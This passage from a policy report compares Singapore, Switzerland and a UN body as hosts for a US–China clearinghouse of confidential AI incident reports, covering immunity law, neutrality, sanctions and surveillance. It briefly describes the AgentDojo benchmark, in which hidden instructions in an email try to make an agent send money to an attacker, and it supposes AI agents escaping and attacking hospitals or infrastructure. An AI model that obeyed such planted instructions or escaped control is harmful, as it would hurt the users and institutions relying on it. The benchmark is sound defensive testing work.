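| Police want a report for a criminal case | It must hand the report over | Other officials decide | It can refuse |
| Cybersecurity officers are investigating an attack on a hospital | It must answer questions and produce records | The office would probably share what it has | It gives only what the host agreement requires, such as facts needed to save lives |
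| A victim asks a court to identify the laboratory | The court may order disclosure | The government may claim that disclosure would harm the public interest | The court cannot order disclosure |
| A minister wants to read the file | The minister would need another agency's legal powers | The minister can direct agencies to share it | It can refuse |

Singapore already hosts bodies that handle sensitive information, including the maritime piracy information centre ReCAAP. INTERPOL, the international police organization, is a closer comparison to a US–China clearinghouse because both countries are members. It is headquartered in France, but in 2015 it opened a large complex in Singapore whose work includes cybercrime. Singapore evidently meets the needs of an organization through which American and Chinese police exchange information.

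INTERPOL is only partly comparable to a clearinghouse for AI laboratories. It belongs to governments, so it doesn't have the membership problem that a group of laboratories would have. Police forces also decide what to send it, knowing that other police forces will read it, whereas a laboratory would mainly fear the police reading its report.

### Pressure on a small state

The usual objection to Singapore is that a small trading state can't say no to either power. Washington could threaten its supply of advanced chips, and Beijing could threaten its trade with China. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN that international relations increasingly depend on "size, leverage, and coercion", and called this a danger to states like his. A host that has to refuse requests for files will probably receive some from governments it depends on.

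The reply is that Singapore's economy depends on both countries trusting it. Tan compared Singapore's hopes for AI with its financial centre, which grew because foreign companies and investors could operate there with confidence, not because the domestic market was large. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026), the minister compared AI safety with aircraft safety, which Singapore has to care about because millions of people pass through its airport, even though it doesn't own Boeing or Airbus. If the government let one power raid the other's files, it would put much more than the clearinghouse at risk, since every bank and technology company in Singapore would wonder whether its own files were next.

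This is a good argument against an open raid, but it is less convincing about a quiet request between intelligence services, because a betrayal that nobody discovers does no harm to a reputation. It also wrongly assumes that both powers want the same thing from Singapore. Teo has described a "trusted node" as a place that keeps its access to the most sophisticated technology because the owners know nobody there will abuse it. For Washington, abuse includes letting restricted technology reach China. Beijing knows that Singapore therefore earns some of Washington's trust by keeping such technology from Chinese companies.

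Wong was confident that Singapore would have room to do business with both countries, but only "so long as the two superpowers do not collide". The clearinghouse would also have to protect its files if they did collide.

The clearinghouse would be wise not to rely only on Singapore's willingness to refuse American or Chinese demands for its files. It could encrypt each file so that opening it takes two keys, one held by an American staff member and the other by a Chinese one. Someone who seized or copied the server could not read the files, and Singapore could truthfully tell either government that it had no means of opening them, which is safer for a small state than refusing. The arrangement would work only if both employees had immunity. If one country called its staff home, nobody could read the stored reports until they returned, and any report that reached its deletion date before then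 would be lost. Depositors would probably prefer that inconvenience to leaving the whole archive with the other country.

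## Switzerland as host

Switzerland has a longer tradition of neutrality than any other likely host, and its law gives private bodies a way to obtain immunity, which Singapore's law seems to lack. But in 2022 it joined European sanctions on Russia, and for decades American intelligence secretly owned a Swiss encryption company. The Swiss government is not known to have offered to host a clearinghouse.

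### Neutrality as law and as policy

The European powers recognized Swiss neutrality in 1815, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland’s policy of neutrality*. Since then, "neutrality" has come to mean two things.

The law of neutrality dates from the Hague Conventions of 1907 and applies only to wars between states, so it does not cover a trade war or a subpoena. A neutral state must stay out of these wars, give neither side military support and keep both off its territory, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Neutrality* (2026). It must also treat both sides equally in private exports of military equipment. In return, other states must respect its territory.

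The policy of neutrality covers whatever else Switzerland chooses to do to make its neutrality believable, and the government can adjust the policy as circumstances change.

The policy matters more to a depositor, because a Hangzhou laboratory is much more likely to face Western sanctions than a war. Swissinfo's *Why Switzerland stopped short of formally sanctioning Ukraine* explains that the Embargo Act lets the Swiss government copy sanctions from the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or Switzerland's "most important trading partners". If the EU sanctioned the laboratory and Switzerland followed, the clearinghouse might have to stop sending it warnings. The host agreement should therefore exempt the clearinghouse's exchanges from all Swiss sanctions except those the UN Security Council requires. China can veto Security Council sanctions, so they are unlikely to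 affect a Chinese laboratory.

Only legal immunity, not the law or the policy, can stop a Swiss judge from ordering the clearinghouse to hand over a file.

### Sanctions on Russia and the September vote

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland adopted all the EU's sanctions on Russian people and companies. *Switzerland joins EU sanctions against Russia despite neutral status since 1815* (Shields and Koltrowitz, 2022) called this a sharp deviation from the country's traditional neutrality. That August, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, and a Russian foreign ministry spokesman said Switzerland had "lost the status of a neutral state", DW reported. Russia's ambassador later told a Swiss newspaper that Swiss mediation was "out of the question", according to Swissinfo's *Ambassador*.

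Switzerland restricted exports to Ukraine, including helmets and body armour, because the law of neutrality forbids military support even for a country that has been attacked. European governments complained that Ukraine could not get Swiss-made weapons, and Russia objected to Swiss sanctions.

Swiss opponents of the sanctions forced a national vote on stricter neutrality. Their initiative would have barred Switzerland from sanctioning states at war unless the UN had done so, and from cooperating with military alliances unless it faced an attack, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*. Moscow urged the Swiss to support it (Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution*). On 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of voters and every canton rejected it. Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said this was "not a vote against neutrality"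 and that the government would keep deciding about sanctions case by case.

The rejected neutrality initiative would have done little for a Chinese laboratory in peacetime, because it covered only sanctions on states at war. Its rejection matters more for a war over Taiwan, because the Swiss government remains free to join Western sanctions on China when a Chinese depositor would most want it to stay out. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reported the vote without criticism and quoted Cassis at length, but a news agency's tone is weak evidence of the Chinese government's view.

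Russia's behaviour since 2022 is somewhat reassuring. By May 2026 Switzerland had facilitated talks between Russia and Ukraine in Geneva, according to Swissinfo, even though Russia had declared that the Swiss were no longer neutral. A government that rejects Swiss neutrality can evidently still hold talks there, but it would probably be more reluctant to store its companies' secrets there.

### Relations with Washington and Beijing

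American and Chinese officials know Switzerland well as a meeting place. They held AI talks there in 2024. Bessent and He Lifeng, who later led the AI dialogue in New York, met in Geneva in May 2025 and agreed to cut their countries' tariffs on each other for 90 days. People involved in unofficial contacts also visit the city. Brookings' *From Geneva* is an interview, recorded at a UN conference there, with R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security.

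In August 2025, Washington put a 39 per cent tariff on many Swiss goods, one of the highest rates it set for any country. In November the two governments agreed to lower it to 15 per cent, and Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States. Although the dispute had nothing to do with AI, it showed that Washington will put heavy pressure on a friendly state and that Switzerland will make large concessions to end it.

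The case of the bank UBS is a worse precedent for a depositor. In 2009 American investigators wanted the names of UBS clients they suspected of evading tax, which Swiss law protected. The Swiss government agreed to provide details of about 4,450 accounts. A Swiss court ruled in January 2010 that the agreement lacked a sufficient legal basis, so parliament approved it that June and the transfers went ahead. The case weakens the argument by Singapore's defenders that a financial centre would not dare to betray confidential files, since Switzerland did roughly that, openly and by a vote of parliament, and is still a financial centre.

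The UBS clients relied on ordinary Swiss law, which parliament could change. A host agreement would be harder to set aside, because every international organization in Geneva depends on a similar promise. The case is still a good reason to keep depositors' names out of the archive.

China has fewer grievances against Switzerland. The Swiss recognized the People's Republic in January 1950, earlier than most Western states, and their free trade agreement with China took effect in 2014. Switzerland did not adopt the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs. Beijing could take this as proof that case-by-case neutrality sometimes works in its favour, but some people in Washington will conclude that the Swiss put trade first.

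### The Crypto AG affair

Crypto AG, a company near Zug, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and had some of the machines built with weaknesses that let them read customers' messages. The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Journalists revealed the operation in February 2020.

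That November, a Swiss parliamentary committee reported that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. The Swiss service later used the weaknesses to read foreign messages, and the cabinet as a whole did not learn of the arrangement until late 2019. The Swiss government denies that the operation violated the law of neutrality, and legal scholars disagree about whether it did.

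The Crypto AG affair shows that being based in Switzerland does not guarantee an organization's independence, and that a host's ministers can make a promise in good faith while their intelligence service acts against it. Beijing was never a Crypto AG customer, but a Chinese laboratory's lawyers will certainly know the story, and they may suspect that US intelligence would read whatever a clearinghouse in Switzerland received.

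A defender of Switzerland could answer that its parliament investigated and published its findings, which few countries would have done. Crypto AG was also an ordinary company whose customers could not inspect how its machines worked. The clearinghouse, by contrast, could let engineers from both countries examine its encryption software, build it from the published code and check that the server runs that version. The two-key arrangement suggested for Singapore would need the same inspection, because requiring two keys doesn't protect the data if someone has weakened the encryption itself.

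### Who can get immunity

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) lets the government grant inviolable archives, immunity from courts and exemption from entry rules to thirteen kinds of institution, of which treaty organizations are the simplest case. An ordinary international non-governmental organization (NGO) can receive subsidies, hire foreigners more easily and possibly get a tax exemption, but Article 24 denies it privileges and immunities.

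A private association of American and Chinese laboratories might look like an NGO to the Swiss foreign ministry. It would have to qualify under another heading, and four are worth considering:

- An "international institution" needs a structure like that of an intergovernmental organization, tasks of a governmental kind, and recognition in a treaty, a resolution or a policy document adopted by a group of states.
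- A "quasi-governmental" organization needs states or public bodies as a majority of its members, which would exclude a laboratories' association.
- An "independent commission" can be set up by Switzerland itself. However, it needs broad international support, its mandate must be temporary, and its task must be to examine an issue. Passing on incident reports would stretch that definition.
- An "other international body" can receive immunity "by way of exception". It must work closely with states, or with international organizations based in Switzerland, on tasks that are normally theirs. It must also play a key role in an important area of international relations, have wide international recognition and need the privileges to do its job.

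The last category fits the clearinghouse best. The Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007) allows a body in that category to receive every privilege in the Act, but the government decides how many to grant after considering the body's structure, official connections and prominence.

A new clearinghouse would have no prominence. Laboratories won't file sensitive reports until the clearinghouse has immunity, and the Swiss government may not grant immunity until the clearinghouse has shown that it matters. Washington and Beijing could solve this by naming the clearinghouse in a joint statement and asking it to do a specific job. That would provide recognition and a link to states, and it would be much easier for the two governments than a treaty.

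### Bodies that already have it

*The 46 organisations and secretariats in Switzerland* (Permanent Mission of Switzerland in Geneva, 2025) lists thirteen "other international bodies" with agreements on their privileges or status. They include the World Economic Forum and the International Olympic Committee, so the exception is fairly broad. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private organization that mediates in armed conflicts, has had an agreement since 2015 and presumably holds files of interest to several governments.

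The table shows how long some bodies waited. The first two are international institutions and the rest are "other international bodies".

| Body | Founded | Swiss agreement signed |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | 2002 | December 2004 |
| Gavi, which finances vaccines | 2000; independent from late 2008 | June 2009 |
| Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates licences with drug companies | 2010 | February 2018 |
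| ICoCA, which oversees private security companies | 2013 | November 2019 |
| Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership | 2018 | March 2021 |
| Fund for Afghan People | 2022 | February 2024 |

ICoCA is probably the closest comparison, because companies belong to it and it examines their failures, and it waited six years. Some of these bodies may have applied late, so the gaps don't measure how fast Swiss officials work. The Global Fund's wait can be measured from its request. Its *Legal Status Update* (2003) records that the board asked for privileges in June 2003, and the agreement followed eighteen months later.

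When the Global Fund signed its headquarters agreement with Switzerland, it was supporting 300 programmes in 130 countries, according to its *Headquarters Agreement signed with Swiss Government* (2004). Gavi also had a strong record, and the Swiss government gave it the privileges and immunities normally given to intergovernmental organizations. It did so because Gavi's tasks were essentially those of a state and the public sector dominated its board and funding, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Federal Council concludes a Host Country Agreement with the GAVI Alliance* (2009). A clearinghouse run and funded by laboratories could not justify the same treatment on those grounds.

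### What the Global Fund obtained

The Global Fund's agreement would be a good first draft for the clearinghouse's own. It protects the Fund's archives, documents and "data storage media" wherever they are, grants the Fund immunity from "every form of legal process" with a few exceptions such as car accidents, and allows it to use codes. Swiss officials cannot enter the building without the director's express consent. The agreement also makes the official papers and storage media of all staff inviolable, which goes further than the UN's 1946 convention.

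Foreign staff and their families are exempt from Swiss immigration restrictions. This would be a big advantage for the clearinghouse, because Americans and Chinese, as non-EU nationals, would otherwise compete for work permits under an annual quota.

The agreement took effect on the day the two sides signed it. Swiss courts can apply a treaty directly if it is clear enough, so a promise in the clearinghouse's host agreement would be less likely to be missing from domestic law than in Singapore.

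Article 27 is the main weakness. It lets the Swiss government take "the precautions necessary for the security of Switzerland" and requires it to consult the Fund only "as rapidly as circumstances allow". This hardly matters for a health charity, but officials could easily find a security reason to intervene in an office where Chinese and American engineers handle reports about dangerous AI agents. The clearinghouse's version should allow precautions such as expelling an employee or closing the building, but prohibit officials from reading the files.

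Either side can end the agreement with two years' notice, more than the one-year minimum suggested earlier, but the agreement has no provision for the archive afterwards. The Host State Act also lets the government revoke privileges that are abused. The clearinghouse would need to add a clause that keeps existing deposits inviolable in both cases.

The clearinghouse would still have little legal protection outside Switzerland. The Global Fund (2019) reported that, seventeen years after its founding, it had privileges in only fourteen countries, including the United States but not China. Aziz (2009) notes in *Privileges and Immunities of Global Public Private Partnerships* that the International Law Commission's draft definition of an international organization leaves out bodies founded under national law. A foreign judge could therefore decide that a Swiss foundation is not an international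 organization, whatever status Switzerland gives it.

### Swiss blocking statutes

Swiss criminal law gives even an ordinary association some protection from foreign investigators. Article 271 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission. Swiss law treats gathering evidence for a court as an official act, even in a private lawsuit. An American lawyer who flew to Geneva to take compulsory testimony from a clearinghouse engineer, or a Chinese security officer who came to interrogate one, could face up to three years in prison.

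Article 271 has several exceptions. The Swiss authorities can give permission, and foreign prosecutors and courts can ask them to gather the evidence through official legal assistance. A company that is a party to a foreign case can usually hand over its own documents voluntarily. But in 2021 the Federal Supreme Court held that a Swiss asset manager had broken the article by giving American prosecutors files that identified clients. By the same reasoning, the clearinghouse's director could refuse an informal American request for a depositor's name because granting it might be a crime.

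Article 273 protects business secrets. It forbids anyone to obtain such a secret for a foreign government, organization or company, or to make one available to them. Read literally, this describes the clearinghouse's daily work, which is to take a Hangzhou laboratory's confidential account and send it to a company in San Francisco. Two limits on the offence should keep the staff out of trouble:

- The secret must have a sufficient connection to Switzerland, which most of the reports would lack until they reached the Geneva office.
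- The owner of the secret can consent to disclosure, unless the secret also affects other people's interests or the state's.

The filing form should therefore include the laboratory's written consent to onward transfer, but that consent would not cover someone else's secrets. If an AI agent broke into a Swiss drug company, a detailed report might describe the company's network, and the clearinghouse staff would have to remove that description before sharing the report.

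Both articles protect Swiss sovereignty and the Swiss economy, so they are a poor substitute for immunity. They don't stop a Swiss prosecutor from seizing the file for a Swiss case, or from collecting it for an American prosecutor who requests it through the proper channel. They also have limited effect abroad. In a 1987 case about a French blocking statute, the U.S. Supreme Court held that such laws do not deprive American courts of the power to order a party before them to produce evidence. A laboratory in San Francisco therefore could not rely on Article 271 to avoid producing its own copy.

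### Police and intelligence powers

Without immunity, the clearinghouse would have to obey Swiss prosecutors, who can order an association to produce documents and can search its premises and computers. The association could ask for seized files to be sealed, and a court would then decide whether the prosecutor may read them. This is more protection than an ordinary company has in Singapore, but a court would probably unseal a report that helped identify who had attacked a hospital.

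Since September 2017, the Federal Intelligence Service has had wider powers to tap communications, bug rooms and break into computers when investigating espionage, terrorism, weapons proliferation or attacks on critical infrastructure. It needs approval from the Federal Administrative Court and then from the defence minister, who must consult two other ministers. A clearinghouse could attract its attention on at least two of those grounds, since an escaped AI agent might attack infrastructure and some staff would come from a country whose spies the service watches.

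The service can also search internet traffic that crosses the border by cable. In a ruling published in December 2025, the Federal Administrative Court found that the law did not protect people well enough against abuse of this power, but gave lawmakers five years to fix the problem instead of stopping the searches at once. Almost everything the clearinghouse sent or received would cross the border. Immunity for the archive would not clearly cover a message on a cable outside the building, so laboratories should encrypt reports before sending them.

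Proposed changes to another set of rules worried Swiss technology companies more. In January 2025 the government published a draft ordinance that would have extended surveillance duties to more online communication services. Services with more than 5,000 users would have had to identify their users, and the largest would also have had to keep records for six months of who communicated with whom. Providers would have had to remove encryption they had applied themselves, but not end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo. The email company Proton and the messaging company Threema objected. Proton threatened to leave Switzerland and began moving some of its equipment abroad.

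The clearinghouse's numbered mailboxes might count as a communication service under such rules, but it would have perhaps a few hundred users, far below the proposed threshold. The rules could still expose it indirectly if it rented email or storage from a larger Swiss company, whose records could show which laboratory had written to the clearinghouse on the day after a break-in. The clearinghouse should therefore run its own mailboxes, and its lawyers should check the current ordinance before it opens.

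The dispute also affects Switzerland's reputation. Companies such as Proton had advertised their Swiss address as a guarantee of privacy, and one of them concluded that the guarantee might not last. A host agreement would protect the clearinghouse from most such changes in ordinary law.

### Universities, diplomats and testing

Switzerland's technical strength is in its universities. The two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre to release an open language model called Apertus in September 2025. The centre's Alps computer has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, far more than a clearinghouse would need to repeat an escape test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in Zurich, so the clearinghouse could recruit people who already understand frontier models.

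In 2024 ETH researchers helped create AgentDojo, a set of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests for AI agents. For example, an agent reads a user's email, and one message contains hidden instructions to send money to an attacker. The test measures whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether it obeys the attacker. The US AI Safety Institute later used AgentDojo to study agent hijacking. Clearinghouse staff who knew such methods could judge whether a laboratory's account of an escape was plausible.

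Unlike Britain and Singapore, Switzerland is not known to have a state institute for testing frontier models. University researchers can choose their subjects and publish their work, and are less used to checking a confidential report within days. The clearinghouse could contract ETH or EPFL to check reports, but the host agreement would also have to cover the university's staff and its copies of the reports.

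Swiss officials have experience with confidential reports of cyberattacks. Since April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours, and the centre and its predecessors have exchanged warnings with such companies for about two decades. This is closer to a clearinghouse's work than anything in Singapore's public record. But the duty covers only cyberattacks, so it would not apply to an AI agent that misbehaved without attacking anyone. Swiss companies have also been reporting to their own government rather than to foreign competitors.

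Geneva also has people who know how to run an international office, such as diplomats, interpreters and lawyers who have negotiated immunities. Most of the organizations they come from work much more slowly than an AI laboratory. They would be useful for the host agreement and for disputes between depositors, but engineers should decide what goes into a warning.

### The 2027 summit in Geneva

Switzerland will hold the next global AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with a UN agency's annual AI conference, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. One of the summit's two priorities is the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The government expects to spend about 6 million francs on the event and has appointed as its delegate Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025 (Swissinfo's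 *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*).

A government about to host a summit wants something concrete to announce, so this may be the best time to ask Switzerland to host the clearinghouse. But if the clearinghouse applied in December 2026 and waited as long as the Global Fund did, it would get its agreement in June 2028, a year after the summit. The Host State Act offers a faster route, because it allows the cabinet to let the foreign ministry grant temporary privileges. Two years of privileges would be enough for a pilot with unnamed reports, provided that the terms protected those reports after the privileges expired.

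The summit could also harm the clearinghouse. Washington may see the summit as another attempt at global regulation and might then distrust a clearinghouse launched there. It would be safer for the two governments to announce their support separately and for Switzerland to handle the paperwork quietly.

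## A United Nations body as host

A United Nations office in Geneva would already have the immunities that a private association might wait years to get from the Swiss government. The United States and China have both joined the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, so each has already promised to treat the organization's archives as inviolable. A new foundation in Singapore or Switzerland could not offer depositors that promise. The obstacle is political, because the Trump administration has attacked the UN's work on AI throughout 2026. An American laboratory would take a risk by sending reports of its worst failures to an organization that the White House accuses of trying to stifle the industry.

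### Five possible homes

People who suggest "the UN" as a host could mean any of five bodies, and the two with AI in their names are the least suitable.

| Body | Could it take confidential reports from companies? | Who chooses its people | Who could change its mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | No. It summarizes existing research | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The General Assembly |
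| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No. It is an open meeting of up to two days a year | The Assembly's president picks two co-chairs | The General Assembly |
| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Possibly, if the Secretary-General gave it the task | The Secretary-General | The Secretary-General, or the Assembly through the budget |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Possibly, if its members agreed that AI incidents are its business | Member states elect the leaders, and the ITU's own secretary-general hires the staff | A conference of all members every four years |
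| New unit created by resolution | Yes, if the resolution says so | Normally the Secretary-General | The General Assembly |

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the panel and the Dialogue. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write one main report a year, which has to synthesize "existing research". That does not include a laboratory's unpublished account of an escaped AI agent, and part-time experts with other employers would be poorly placed to keep such an account confidential. The Dialogue exists for "open, transparent and inclusive discussions", so private reports would defeat its purpose. The Assembly also told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources, which leaves little money for engineers or secure servers.

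The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies advises the Secretary-General on technology policy. Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel with the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The office could probably begin accepting reports sooner than the other possible hosts. But it also promotes international AI governance, and an American laboratory might be as reluctant to admit problems to the office as a Chinese laboratory would be to admit them to the CAC. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor could give the office different priorities.

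The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards for telecommunications. It is used to dealing with industry, as its members include more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations alongside 194 states, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). China and the United States have also each accepted a secretary-general from the other country. Houlin Zhao of China ran the ITU from 2015 to 2022, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States has run it since. She won a second term on 12 November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes.

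The ITU's legal protection in the United States is weaker than the UN's. A separate 1947 convention covers specialized agencies such as the ITU, and the United States never joined it. In American courts, the ITU depends on the International Organizations Immunities Act, whose benefits the President can limit or revoke.

The ITU's timetable is an even bigger problem. Only its Plenipotentiary Conference can amend its constitution, and that conference meets every four years, as CTU's *Preparations towards the ITU PP-26* (2026) explains. The latest ended in Doha on 27 November. Beforehand, CEPA's *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters* warned of proposals to expand the ITU's remit into the internet, cybersecurity and AI. The 179 states that took part agreed to promote AI standards and best practices and to help developing countries build skills, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen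 global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). None of the priorities listed in that article involves receiving reports of AI incidents. The ITU's 48-member Council might approve a pilot before the next conference, due in 2030, but a laboratory would want a firmer basis than that before sharing its files.

The UN could create a new unit with rules written for the clearinghouse. The General Assembly did something similar in December 2016, when it created an office to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. That office holds confidential material supplied by people who would be in danger if it leaked. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which is part of the wider UN system, also collects restricted reports on reactor faults, so UN officials already handle sensitive files. But Russia and China voted against the Syria office, and the Syrian government refused to work with it. A majority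 could likewise create a clearinghouse over American objections, but it could not force American laboratories to file reports.

### The July meeting in Geneva

The Global Dialogue held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

Washington sent a working-level official, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office. Tanner and colleagues report that she spoke about adoption and economic growth. Richardson (2026), who attended, writes in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that she said companies often understand AI development better than governments do, and that governments should involve industry in shaping standards. That is close to the reasoning behind a clearinghouse run by laboratories, though Strickland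 was not talking about one. The United States had voted against the panel five months earlier, so her attendance at least shows that it had not decided on a boycott.

The panel presented its first report at the session. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, refused to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicize the panel's evidence. They had little choice, since the founding resolution requires the report to be "non-prescriptive". The refusal probably helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree, but it also makes the panel an unlikely operator of a service that would have to decide several times a month whether to send a warning.

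Before the meeting, organizers asked governments, companies and others what mattered most. Governments put capacity-building (helping poorer countries build and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. A clearinghouse that depended on the Assembly for its budget would have to compete for money with capacity-building.

Neither the Dialogue nor the panel is certain to continue. The Dialogue has one more session scheduled, in New York in May 2027, and the panel members' terms end in February 2029. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews them in the session that opens in September 2027, so a clearinghouse attached to either could lose its host within a year of opening.

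Tanner and colleagues summarized a discussion in which several experts were mildly positive about the Geneva meeting. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra. Others at the UN want it to do more. Richardson notes that Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, told a side event that the world needed a path towards an AI governance agency. Her remark would have given any American official who heard it fresh evidence for the view that small UN bodies on AI grow into large ones.

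### Beijing's support

China has backed a UN role for years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to build superhuman AI, collects the official statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In October 2023 the Chinese foreign ministry supported discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in January 2025 that China was ready to help write "robust rules" with the UN at the centre. In July 2026 Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI under human control.

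MIRI picked statements that make cooperation look possible, so they are not a balanced sample of Chinese policy. None of them says that a Chinese laboratory may send an incident report to UN staff. China has also stayed out of some efforts to write rules. Like the United States, it did not join September's call for binding safeguards on frontier models, according to Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*.

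When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February, China's representative urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). Beijing seems to value the UN partly as a place to speak for developing countries, which make up most of the membership. A private exchange between the richest AI companies in two countries would do little for that purpose.

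Chinese support could even make American acceptance harder to win. Washington says it will prevent an "institution to govern AI," and if Beijing praised the clearinghouse in those terms, it would look like the first step toward one.

### Washington's objections

The American position has hardened since August 2025, when the Assembly adopted the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue without a vote. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists 31 UN bodies and 35 others. A country can't resign from a department of the UN Secretariat, so for the UN bodies "withdrawal" means ending participation and funding as far as American law permits. According to *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate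 bodies* (JURIST, 2026), the White House complained that many of the 66 promoted "global governance". The list does not include the ITU, the digital office, the panel or the Dialogue, but according to the order the review is still going on.

Five weeks later the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

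Later that month Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, made the same argument at a summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He named the Global Dialogue as one of the forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", and argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and holds back poorer countries. His objection to focusing on safety is a problem for a clearinghouse, which would deal only with safety.

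Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He repeated the point to the APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, but added that AI had "some bad elements" which "we have to be very careful in managing", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). By then he had agreed to the bilateral incident channel with Xi. He evidently accepts some cooperation with China on AI dangers, but objects to doing it through an international authority.

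### What 193 members could do to the files

More than 160 states have joined the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, so a UN clearinghouse would start with legal protections in those countries that a private foundation would have to negotiate with each one.

The convention protects UN files from individual states, but it does not stop the members from collectively deciding to release them. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down hospitals in a country that has no AI industry. That country's courts could not compel access to the clearinghouse's archive, but its ambassador could ask the General Assembly to instruct the UN to reveal which laboratory had built the agent, and many governments would sympathize. The founding resolution could forbid any release without the depositor's written consent, but a later Assembly could amend it, possibly when anger over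 the incident was greatest.

Governments also have quieter ways to see what a UN office is doing. Since 2004, any member state has been able to request the full text of the UN's internal audit reports, although the auditors can withhold confidential parts. A committee of all 193 member states also examines the UN's budget. Its delegates could reasonably ask how many reports the clearinghouse handles, from which countries and at what cost, and the answers might help them guess who had filed a report.

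Deciding who receives the reports would be even harder. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, called in February for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries". A UN office partly funded by these countries would struggle to justify sending warnings only to laboratories in two countries. But if it sent reports to every UN member, Iran and North Korea would get them too. American export rules would not allow that for controlled technology, and no laboratory would want it for anything else. The clearinghouse could publish a general summary and send the full reports only to companies able to use them, but the General Assembly could reopen that compromise at each session.

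Legitimacy is a good argument for the UN. In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, Singapore's digital minister said that the UN's "unique value lies in its legitimacy and inclusiveness" (Teo, 2026). Those qualities matter a great deal for rules meant to bind every country, but less for a warning from one group of engineers to another, which needs discretion and speed.

UN decisions also take a long time. World leaders agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024. The Assembly settled its terms in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, and the first report came out that July, almost two years after the original decision. Unlike the panel, which handles no secrets and has no engineers to recruit, a clearinghouse would need confidentiality rules and a technical team, and 193 governments could negotiate every clause about who may read the files.

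If the UN hosts the clearinghouse, it should put the office in Geneva, because Chinese engineers would need American visas to work at UN headquarters in New York.

### Would a technical service be different?

A supporter of a UN host could answer that all these speeches are about regulation. The clearinghouse would not write rules or punish anyone, so the US government might tolerate it, as it tolerates the ITU.

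The US government nominated Bogdan-Martin for her second term at the ITU in a diplomatic note that enclosed a letter from Secretary of State Marco Rubio. She ran unopposed. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance," according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). He also said it was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cybersecurity threats. The same month, Trump directed the Treasury by executive order to set up a voluntary domestic clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity flaws, as Tanner and colleagues note. The administration therefore does not object to the basic idea of a clearinghouse.

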